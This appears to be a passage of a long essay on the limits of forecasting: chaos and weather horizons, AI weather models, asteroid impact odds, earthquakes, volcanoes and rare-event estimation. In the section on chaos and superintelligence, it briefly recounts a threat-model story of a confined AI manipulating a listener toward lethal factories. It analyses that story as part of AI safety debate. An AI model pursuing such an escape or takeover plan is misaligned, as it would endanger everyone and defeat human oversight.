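If all functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. The functions 001, 010 and 100, written as their values at points 1, 2 and 3, form such a set, and no order of checking the points finds the 1 sooner on average than any other. The set 000, 100, 110 and 111 is not closed, because shuffling 100 can give 010. A searcher who starts at point 1 finds a 1 immediately in three of these four functions, but one who starts at point 3 does so in only one.

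Igel and Toussaint show that closed sets are rare. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of the eight functions above are closed, and with ten points the share falls to about one in 10³⁰⁵. Practical problems are unlikely to form closed sets, because neighbouring points tend to have similar values. Shuffling the heights on a real map would often put the lowest ground next to the highest, which seldom happens in real terrain. Igel and Toussaint call this result only a "free appetizer", because it guarantees that some methods are better than others but doesn't identify them.

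They also prove a version for unequal probabilities, in which all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if functions that are shuffled versions of each other are equally likely. The unequal probabilities in the table meet this condition, so a pattern that makes prediction 80 percent accurate doesn't help in deciding where to look for a 1. Finding a 1 raises the probability of another by the same amount at every remaining point. A pattern can therefore help predict outcomes without helping to find plans.

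### Assumptions that data can't supply

Every predictor still needs assumptions about the world, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that experience alone can't justify them. Using past problems to choose assumptions for the next one is itself a learning task, so the same counting argument applies. In their example, each creature computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives a day if it gives the right output for that day's input. If all functions are equally common at the start, creatures that survive three days have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving the fourth. Evolution can produce good predictors only if some functions are more common to begin with, as they would be if simple molecular machinery computed simple functions more often.

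Ebtekar and colleagues propose starting from Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, because of the halting problem. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, so they measure length relative to all the information a predictor already has. They prove that another method can then do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. Even a reasoner with unlimited computing power would therefore need more information to improve on this ideal.

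The simplest pattern can still be wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues give a cubic formula for which f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8, f(11) = 11 and f(0) = 9. Most people who saw only the first three values would guess that f(0) = 0.

Testing protects against such mistakes only while new cases resemble the old ones. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 test examples to choose the best of 100 million models, its error rate on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate. The calculation assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the test examples. An unprecedented disaster may come from a different source, and AI forecasts can fail outside their training data for the same reason. A century without a certain kind of disaster doesn't establish whether one will happen next year or never.

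Some unprecedented events are predictable. Engineers could plan the first Moon landing because the laws of physics they had tested on Earth also hold on the Moon. A superintelligence that knew more such laws could foresee first-time disasters that people would miss. But it couldn't be sure of foreseeing them all, since no amount of past data can prove that a pattern will continue.

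## Weather, pinball and the forecasting horizon of chaotic systems

Chaotic systems, like a pencil balanced on its tip, are hard to forecast because nobody can measure their starting state precisely enough, and the errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some forecasts have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. That limit depends on how fast errors grow, which researchers have studied most closely in the weather.

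### How error growth sets a horizon

Ganguly's formula for how long a forecast lasts is easy to derive if we leave out the constant C. A starting error δ that grows at a constant rate λ becomes δe^(λt) after time t. Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error, Δ, and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. It is a few days for large weather systems and millions of years for planetary orbits. For chaotic activity in neurons, it is typically less than a second, according to the page *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) by AI Impacts, the research group that also published Heninger and Johnson's essay.

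The forecasting horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so making measurements ten times more precise adds only about 2.3 Lyapunov times, however precise they already are.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball shows how short a forecasting horizon can be. In a simplified version of the game, a ball moves without friction on a flat table and bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 centimetres.

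Two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, and hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, the direction its surface faces differs by at least d/R radians between the two points of impact. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

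| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 centimetres |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |
| 0.1 picometres | 16.2 |

An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit or miss the next disk. The measurements in each row of the table are a thousand times finer than those in the row above, but each improvement extends the forecast by only about four bounces.

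An 80-gram pinball is heavy enough that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics allows errors much smaller than the atomic-sized ones Heninger and Johnson say it guarantees. If the ball moves at a metre per second, the errors could be as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Even errors that small would raise the limit on prediction only to about 22 bounces.

### Lorenz's two results

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published two results about prediction that people often confuse. In 1963 he showed that in a system of only three equations, two almost identical starting states can soon lead to very different outcomes. The horizon formula describes such a system well. The horizon is finite for any given δ, but it has no upper limit, because every tenfold improvement in measurement extends it by the same amount of time.

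In 1969 Lorenz argued that each time forecasters measure the atmosphere in finer detail, they extend the forecast by less than the time before. This is because the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to storm systems more than a thousand kilometres across, and errors in the small motions grow faster and spread to the larger ones.

Suppose errors take five days to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half as wide, and each halving of size multiplies the time by 0.63, a ratio that simple turbulence theory gives for small motions in the atmosphere. The steps then take 5, 3.1, 2 and 1.25 days, and so on. Infinitely many steps add up to only 13.5 days, so even arbitrarily fine measurements could not extend the forecasting horizon beyond that.

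Lorenz derived this stronger claim, which many researchers call the real butterfly effect, from a simplified model of turbulence, so it is not a theorem about the atmosphere. In that model, the cap disappears if small motions contain little enough of the wind's energy. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites critics who consider the model unsuitable for estimating the cap because it leaves out processes that drive real storms. The paper traces the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who studied an early model in which errors doubled every five days.

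### Measuring the limit with near-identical forecasts

Modern estimates come from running a weather model several times from almost identical starting states. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used the 9-kilometre global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They ran two sets of ten 20-day forecasts from each of six start dates in December 2015 and June 2016. The starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty about the atmosphere in one set, and by a tenth as much in the other.

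The forecasts for the mid-latitudes took 10 to 12 days to drift as far apart as randomly chosen weather states when their starting conditions differed by realistic amounts, and 14 to 15 days when the differences were smaller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better data could add three to five days to useful forecasts, which then reached about 10 days ahead, up from 7 three decades earlier. The limits are shorter for smaller weather features, at less than 10 days for those under 1,000 kilometres across and less than three days for those under 200.

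The gains shrink as the data improve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's starting errors would add about two days. If every further halving did the same, a tenfold improvement would add almost seven days and a thousandfold improvement 20. In the simulations, the tenfold improvement added only three to five days, and the curve that the team fitted to the errors leaves almost nothing to gain beyond that. The curve follows the equation

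dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, and α is its growth rate in large weather systems. The term β is the rate at which small-scale processes such as thunderstorms feed in new error. While ε is small, solving the equation gives a modified horizon:

T ≈ (1/α) ln[(Δ + β/α) / (δ + β/α)].

If β is zero, this is the earlier formula. If β is above zero, β/α acts like a starting error that no measurement can remove, so T stays finite even when δ is zero. The two formulas therefore express the difference between Lorenz's 1963 and 1969 results.

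Experiments of this kind measure how quickly runs of the same model diverge, but real forecasts also contain model errors. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh raised this concern about the study. Sun (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answers that it doesn't apply to the intrinsic limit. That is true by definition, since the intrinsic limit assumes a perfect model, but the estimate of that limit still depends on whether simulated thunderstorms spread errors as real ones do. Zhang and colleagues found similar error growth in a 3-kilometre American model, though they had the resources for only one pair of ten-day forecasts. Vonich and Hakim mention other simulations in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

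### AI forecasts and the missing butterfly effect

Most AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather instead of solving physical equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that these models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need far less computing power to run, although they struggle with unprecedented extremes. Leading forecasting centres are adopting them. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather correlate with the actual departures at 0.6 or higher. By this standard, forecasts from a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained were useful for 9.1 days, and those from Pangu-Weather, a 2023 model from Huawei, for 9.3 days. Newer systems may do better, but these figures are close to the 10 days that ECMWF's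 physics-based model had already reached.

AI models also seem to offer a way to test Lorenz's cap with little computing. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) recount their 2023 pilot study, in which tiny errors grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, as if no cap existed. They have since compared six AI models with a physics-based one, using starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty.

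In the most detailed physics-based run, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly in rainy areas. Pangu-Weather and a larger model called Aurora showed no such burst. Some other AI models did, but their bursts came from numerical noise unrelated to rain. In two of these models, the burst disappeared when the team switched to a different kind of processor.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found a similar failure in models built to produce a range of possible forecasts. Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. At wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, only one of their four AI models, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with differences small enough to test for rapid growth, and it failed the test.

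Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Training on all the variables at short intervals produced a rapid burst of error growth much like that in Lorenz 96 itself, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

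Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time is useful for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version, whose errors grow faster, is useful for only 2 days. However, the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, which gives other errors more chances to build up.

The successful networks resemble the coarse descriptions that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata. They learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without following the small ones. This also makes AI models poor evidence about the atmosphere's own limit of predictability, since a network can forecast Lorenz 96 well without reproducing its butterfly effect.

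### Thirty-day skill in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead a forecast could reach from the best possible starting state. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 start times in 2020, a program compared GraphCast's forecast with the actual weather over the following two weeks, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times.

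At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error than the originals, and even the least successful had 77 percent less. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. In 61 cases, the program fitted 32 days of weather instead of 14. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the program needed the outcome as an input. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, and they infer that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month. They argue that errors in small motions may have little effect on large ones, in which case the absence of the butterfly effect in AI models is realistic. They also show that the adjusted forecasts didn't score well merely by being smoother. On average, the adjustments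 strengthened the tropical circulation, which balloon measurements suggest the original data understate.

The main reason to suspect an artefact is that the program could adjust about 10.8 million numbers for each forecast. Because GraphCast is chaotic, small adjustments can greatly change its later output, so some may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell most on day 4, by 21 percent, while GraphCast's error that day fell by 62 percent.

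In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself by fitting about 90,000 parameters. This also cut the ten-day error by 86 percent, so a large improvement doesn't prove that the starting state was wrong. When they instead accepted changes to the starting state only if Pangu-Weather's forecast improved too, GraphCast's error fell by 31 percent instead of 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 percent instead of 14. They now say that possible overfitting makes them less certain that the 30-day result reflects a longer predictability limit in the atmosphere.

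The improvements that carry over to a second model are probably real corrections, although both models were trained on the same reconstructed weather and may share its errors. They suggest forecasts can still get better. Much of the rest of the gain could be an artefact, and the experiments don't show that anyone could forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead. A useful test would be to repeat the fitting on Lorenz 96, where researchers can measure the true horizon directly.

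### The argument from chaos to low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson start from Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 idea that an intellect that knew every force and every position at one instant could calculate the entire future. A physical intellect could know the present only approximately, and for a chaotic system that doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the future beyond the system's horizon. Heninger and Johnson infer that intelligence has diminishing returns in such systems.

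According to AI Impacts, a task can leave little room to improve on human skill either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is too hard for anyone, as with pinball. In chess, by contrast, machines have far surpassed people.

The argument from chaos works best against plans that need a long chain of exact predictions. AI Impacts describes a story in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. That change sets off a series of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. Somewhere along such a chain, a chaotic process would make the next step unpredictable.

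Critics reply that these limits apply to particular questions, and that a superintelligence could be far more capable than people without being close to omniscient. An AI that did the work of trillions of very capable people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, couldn't predict the day of a storm next year, but it would outperform humanity at most other things. It could also choose plans that don't depend on the storm, or steer some events that it can't predict. Heninger and Johnson themselves grant that many tasks leave ample room for better-than-human performance.

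Even weather forecasting can still improve. Zhang and colleagues note that five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks in 2016 had smaller errors than two-day forecasts in 1990. People gained those three days of warning without coming near the limit of predictability, and a superintelligence might gain several more by designing better instruments and using their data better.

AI Impacts also rejects a stronger conclusion by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence on long-term decisions. Their evidence included Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They inferred that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer horizons. AI Impacts answers that executives may need other skills, such as charisma, and that intelligence still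 gives some advantage in chaotic conditions.

We can often predict the statistics of events that we can't predict individually. Nobody can predict where one pinball will be after 30 bounces, but a simulation of a million launches can show how often the ball escapes within five bounces. Heninger and Johnson accept this, but their claim that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days is too pessimistic for forecasts that combine many simulations. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 study by Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher in which such forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days.

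Heninger and Johnson point out exceptions. In some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and in others they depend on the starting state, so even the probabilities of different outcomes are hard to forecast.

A superintelligence that must prevent disasters needs to know only the odds if its defence works wherever and whenever the event occurs. Strong buildings along a whole coast protect people from a hurricane that nobody foresaw. A defence that must be in the right place on the right day needs a forecast of the particular storm. If the defence takes two months to move into position, that forecast would come too late even if Vonich and Hakim's most hopeful estimate is correct.

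## Asteroids, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions

Forecasts of natural hazards can fail because nobody has measured the present state well enough, because small errors grow chaotically, or because nobody understands the physics. Weather forecasters struggle mainly with the first two. The relative importance of these problems differs for asteroids, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, so better instruments and more computing power would improve some forecasts much more than others.

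| Hazard | Warning available today | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Often decades, for well-tracked objects | Unmeasured positions, with chaos at close flybys |
| Collision between planets | Tens of millions of years | Chaotic growth |
| Large earthquake | Seconds, once it has started; before that, only odds | Unmeasured stress and unknown physics |
| Large eruption | Usually days to months, sometimes minutes | Unmeasured magma and partly unknown physics |

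### The rise and fall of an impact probability

On 27 December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that had passed Earth two days earlier. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that monitoring systems soon found a small chance that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032, with enough energy to devastate a city. The table gives NASA's estimates up to 20 February. The last two rows come from *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (ESA, 2025) and *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025).

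| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05 percent |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55 percent |
| 27 January | Just over 1 percent |
| 18 February | 3.1 percent |
| 20 February | Well below 1 percent |
| 25 February | 0.001 percent |
| 8 March | Ruled out |

The asteroid was always going to miss. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, points out that the true probability of an impact is always zero or one, and that any number in between only measures our uncertainty.

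Astronomers knew the plane of the asteroid's orbit well but not how far along the orbit it would be on the day. Its possible positions therefore formed a long, thin strip, and Earth covered a small part of that strip. Let d be the distance from the most likely position to Earth, σ the uncertainty in position (one standard deviation), and w the width of the part of the strip that leads to an impact. If the errors follow a bell curve and w is small, the chance of impact is

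P ≈ (w / σ√(2π)) e^(−d²/2σ²).

For 2024 YR4, w is about 17,000 kilometres, which is more than Earth's diameter because gravity pulls in some objects that would otherwise just miss. In the next table, d stays at 270,000 kilometres, roughly the distance in the last orbit calculated in 2025, and only the uncertainty shrinks.

| Uncertainty σ | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 2,000,000 km | 0.34 percent |
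| 1,000,000 km | 0.65 percent |
| 270,000 km | 1.5 percent |
| 100,000 km | 0.18 percent |
| 50,000 km | 0.000006 percent |

As the strip shrinks, Earth at first fills a larger share of it, so the chance of impact rises. Once Earth lies in the tail of the bell curve, the exponential factor dominates and the chance falls sharply. The chance peaks at about 0.24w/d, when σ equals d. The real peak was twice as high as in the table because new measurements also shift the most likely position. In this simple model, a 3.1 percent chance is possible only if that position was then within about 130,000 kilometres of Earth.

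ESA (2025) called the rise an expected result of better data, which is slightly misleading. A forecaster who expects a probability to rise on average should already have raised it, so a well-calibrated probability has no expected rise. For most newly discovered asteroids the estimated chance of impact soon falls, and the public hears about the few for which it first rises. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) simulated future measurements of 2024 YR4 and found a 70 percent chance that the estimate would pass 1 percent. That looks too high, because an estimate with a 70 percent chance of reaching 1 percent should already be at least 0.7 percent, and NASA's was still only 0.55 percent on 21 January.

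On 4 February, Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, showed simulations in which the asteroid's chance of hitting Earth would probably drop below 0.1 percent but could climb above 20 percent. He also noted that asteroids of this size hit Earth about once in 5,000 years. One in a hundred asteroids given a 1 percent chance of impact should hit, so an alarm at that level should come about once in 50 years.

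### What settled the question

Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how the asteroid faded as it receded, so observers needed ever larger telescopes. A bright Moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. Observers then used some of the world's largest telescopes to take the measurements that ruled out an impact.

Radar might have ruled out an impact weeks earlier. According to Borzych, the Goldstone radar in California could have reached the asteroid only until about 29 December, before anyone had flagged it as unusual. The larger Arecibo radar would probably have ruled out an impact early on, but it collapsed in 2020. More computing power would have made little difference, because the centres calculating the probability of impact had enough computers but too few precise measurements of the asteroid's position. Three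 centres ran their own calculations, and their estimates peaked at 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 percent.

The Moon was still at risk from asteroid 2024 YR4. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in May 2025 raised the chance of a lunar impact in 2032 from 3.8 to 4.3 percent, according to *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025), and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for more data. But de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used Webb to find the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was about 25 times too faint for telescopes on the ground, and ruled out the impact (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

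The new measurements cut the standard deviation of the asteroid's predicted position from 23,000 to 720 kilometres. Before them, the most likely position was about 9,800 kilometres from the centre of the 2,630-kilometre stretch that led to the Moon, and the formula above gives a 4.2 percent chance of impact. Afterwards, the most likely position was 28 standard deviations from the nearest edge of that stretch. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre.

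de Wit and colleagues also considered a 10-metre asteroid on the same orbit. It would have faded from the view of ground telescopes in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1 percent. Two new survey telescopes should multiply the rate of discovery by about ten, and many of the new objects will be small. Unless astronomers also get more telescopes that can follow faint objects, better surveys will produce more alarms that nobody can quickly resolve.

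### Keyholes

Asteroid orbits are usually easy to calculate decades ahead because errors grow slowly, but a close flyby of a planet can magnify those errors enormously within hours.

The asteroid Apophis, about 340 metres wide, will pass roughly six Earth radii from Earth's centre on 13 April 2029. Earth's gravity will lengthen its orbital period, and the closer it passes, the greater the change. Schweickart, Chapman and colleagues explain in *Threat Characterization* that if six of the new orbits took almost exactly seven years, Apophis and Earth would return to the same place together in 2036 and collide. Astronomers call the small range of flyby positions that leads to such a collision a keyhole, and the one for 2036 was about 600 metres wide.

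Two paths 600 metres apart in 2029 would therefore be about one Earth diameter apart in 2036, so the flyby multiplies an error by roughly 20,000. A chaotic system takes ten Lyapunov times to multiply an error by that much. Two such flybys would turn an error of one metre into 400,000 kilometres, about the distance to the Moon. More distant flybys multiply errors by much less. For the asteroid 2009 FD, *Yarkovsky effect detection and updated impact hazard assessment* (2019) calculated that an error would grow by a factor of only 14.6 between encounters in 2185 and 2190.

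Better data can have mixed effects near a keyhole. In *Predicting the Earth Encounters of (99942) Apophis*, Giorgini reports that radar measurements shrank the region of the asteroid's possible positions before the 2029 flyby to 7.3 percent of its former volume. The measurements also moved the predicted flyby closer to Earth, so the uncertainty in the asteroid's position would grow much faster during it.

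Unmeasured properties of the asteroid also affect its path. Its surface absorbs sunlight and gives off the heat in another direction as it rotates, which pushes it very slightly. When Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues assessed the risk in *Yarkovsky-driven impact risk analysis for asteroid (99942) Apophis* (2013), nobody knew how the asteroid's axis was tilted or, therefore, which way this effect was pushing it. Different assumptions about its physical properties changed the estimated chance of an impact in 2036 by up to a factor of a thousand. Some keyholes for impacts in later years were only a few centimetres wide.

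But astronomers only had to show that Apophis would miss the region containing the keyholes, which didn't require measuring its path to the nearest centimetre. Later radar measurements showed that it would miss, and JPL reports no risk of impact for at least a century. A superintelligence with better telescopes, or with radio beacons on dangerous asteroids, could give similar assurances about many more objects, but it still couldn't calculate an exact path through a long series of close flybys.

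### Planets over billions of years

The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but over a much longer timescale. Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about five million years, so errors grow roughly tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, in 100 million years.

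In 2011 Laskar and colleagues found that finer measurements cannot keep extending this forecast, even though the horizon formula implies they should. The limit is like the one Lorenz proposed for the weather. The large asteroids Ceres and Vesta have such chaotic orbits that even very precise measurements could not predict their motion beyond about 400,000 years. Their pull on the planets, though weak, makes it impossible to calculate the exact shape of Earth's orbit more than about 60 million years ahead.

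Researchers can still calculate the odds. In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the solar system's next five billion years. The starting size of Mercury's orbit differed by only 0.38 millimetres from one run to the next. In about 1 percent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun. In one run, the disturbance spread to the other inner planets after more than three billion years, making a collision with Earth possible. More computing power would make these odds more precise but would not show which future will happen.

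### Predicting and forecasting earthquakes

Earthquakes are much harder to forecast than orbits. A fault slips when the stress on it overcomes the friction holding its two sides together. The stress and friction vary from place to place, often ten kilometres or more underground, where seismologists can rarely measure them directly. Seismologists also don't know why some small slips stop and others grow into large earthquakes.

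An earthquake prediction gives the time, place and size of a single earthquake precisely enough to act on, while a probabilistic forecast gives the odds of earthquakes over a period. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72 percent chance that at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more would strike the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. That estimate is enough to justify strict building codes, but not to decide when to evacuate.

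The best-known test of earthquake prediction took place at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas Fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh predicted that the next would come in about 1988 and almost certainly before 1993. Researchers installed a dense network of instruments to record it. The earthquake came in September 2004, with the predicted location and size but more than a decade after the deadline. The instruments recorded no clear warning in the preceding days.

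Robert Geller, David Jackson, Yan Kagan and Francesco Mulargia had already argued in a 1997 article, "Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted", that such efforts were hopeless. In their view, the Earth's crust is always close to failure, so any small earthquake might grow into a large one. The outcome depends on details of stress and strength, across a large volume of rock, that are too fine to measure. They also cited more than a century of failed searches for reliable warning signs.

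This argument is plausible but unproven. It depends on a simplified picture of the crust, and failed searches are weak evidence, as they were for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some large earthquakes have precursors. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Japan two days before the magnitude 9 Tōhoku earthquake of March 2011. Seismologists recognised the first earthquake as a foreshock only after the second, because it had looked like an ordinary earthquake. In California, about one earthquake in 20 is followed by a larger one nearby within a week.

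In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported a more general precursor. They combined satellite positioning data from before 90 large earthquakes and found signs that the faults had begun to slip faster and faster about two hours before rupture. Even if the effect was real, it was far too weak to detect before an individual earthquake. Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard then found that the signal disappeared once they removed noise shared by neighbouring stations, so it is currently poor evidence for a universal warning sign.

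### Machine learning and earthquakes

Machine learning has helped seismologists detect many more small earthquakes in their recordings, but it has not made large ones predictable. Its main rival is a statistical model called ETAS, which treats every earthquake as a possible trigger of others. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) still uses it as the baseline for a neural model. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

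λ(t) = μ + Σ k(m_j) g(t − t_j).

Here μ is the background rate. Each past earthquake j adds a term that grows with its magnitude m_j and shrinks with the time since it happened.

Suppose a region normally has one earthquake of magnitude 3 or more every ten days, and that t days after a strong shock, it has an additional 20/t such earthquakes per day. On day ten, the expected rate is 2.1 a day instead of 0.1. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so the chance of one of magnitude 6 or more that day is about 0.2 percent. That is 21 times the normal risk, but an evacuation would still be a false alarm about 99.8 percent of the time.

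*EPBench* (2025) compared ETAS with four neural networks on short-term prediction. In most tests ETAS predicted over 90 percent of the earthquakes, but its false-alarm rate was also about 90 percent. The networks gave fewer false alarms but missed more earthquakes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ETAS because it is designed to estimate rates, and the number of alarms depends on the threshold a user sets. The 2024 benchmark EarthquakeNPP compared rate forecasts directly, and none of its five neural models beat ETAS.

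The most impressive success so far came in a seven-month trial in China, where an algorithm from the University of Texas at Austin correctly predicted 14 earthquakes a week ahead, missed one and gave eight false alarms. The result is hard to interpret because a prediction could be about 320 kilometres off and still count, and moderate earthquakes are common in the region.

Machine learning does better in the laboratory. In 2017 researchers trained a program to estimate when an artificial fault would slip by analyzing the sounds the fault made. But they had sensors beside a small, simple fault that slipped repeatedly, whereas a large natural fault may rupture once in several centuries. Sensors deep inside real faults might detect similar signals, or they might show that Geller and his co-authors were right. More computing power can't settle the question without new data.

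Better sensors already make it possible to warn people after an earthquake has started. The fastest waves do little damage, and instruments near the source can detect them and send an alert before the slower, stronger waves reach more distant places. A city 100 kilometres away might get about 20 seconds, enough to stop trains but not to evacuate. The area closest to the fault gets little or no warning.

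### How much warning volcanoes give

Volcanoes usually give more warning because magma has to rise before it can erupt. On the way it cracks rock, lifts the ground and releases gas, all of which instruments can detect. The length of the warning varies widely.

| Eruption | Early sign | Time before the main eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo, Philippines, 1991 | Steam explosions | About ten weeks |
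| Chaitén, Chile, 2008 | Earthquakes that residents felt | Little more than a day |
| Ontake, Japan, 2014 | Continuous ground tremor | 11 minutes |

At Pinatubo, scientists raised the alert in stages and tens of thousands of people left in time. The US Geological Survey estimates that this saved at least 5,000 lives. At Ontake, small earthquakes had increased two weeks before the eruption, but the alert stayed at its lowest level and 63 people died or went missing. That eruption was a steam explosion, which can happen without fresh magma reaching the surface and so tends to give fainter warning signals.

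Unrest can also end without an eruption. Between 1982 and 1984 the ground under Pozzuoli, near Naples, rose by almost two metres. The authorities evacuated about 40,000 people, but no eruption followed. Officials made the opposite mistake at Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai in the Pacific, declaring the volcano dormant on 11 January 2022 after several weeks of smaller eruptions. Four days later it produced one of the most powerful explosions ever recorded.

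Many dangerous volcanoes have few or no instruments. Installing more would reduce the number of surprise eruptions and show sooner when magma is moving. More computing power could help turn these measurements into better estimates of where the magma is and how fast it is rising. Forecasters would still have trouble predicting whether it will stop rising, because that depends on its gas content and on weaknesses in the rock that surface instruments can barely detect.

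We know least about whether the largest eruptions can be predicted. A supereruption ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, about 100 times as much as Pinatubo. The last one happened more than 25,000 years ago, so the only evidence about warning signs comes from old rocks. Tim Druitt and colleagues studied crystals from Santorini's Bronze Age eruption, which was smaller but still enormous, and found that much of the magma had arrived during the last century before it, some of it in the final months. Modern instruments would surely have detected the ground rising, but nobody knows whether people could have distinguished this from the unrest at Pozzuoli.

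## Estimating the probability of a very rare catastrophe

Nobody can yet predict the date of the next supereruption, but planners need its probability to decide how much to spend on protection. The historical record contains almost no such events. Forecasters can add simulated examples, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on whether the simulation is right about conditions nobody has observed.

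### What plain simulation costs

The simplest method is to run a simulation N times and count how often the event happens. If its probability is p, the expected count is Np, and the actual count typically differs from this by about √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). Reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 100 occurrences, which means about 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million event. If each run covers one year, a climate model that simulates ten years a day would need about 27,000 years to finish.

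With far fewer runs, the count is almost always zero. As Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), we can't tell from a count of zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

If an event has probability p in each of N independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to about 5 percent when p is 3/N. N trials without the event therefore show only that p is below about 3/N, at 95 percent confidence. For example, a century without a particular kind of disaster is consistent with an annual risk of 3 percent.

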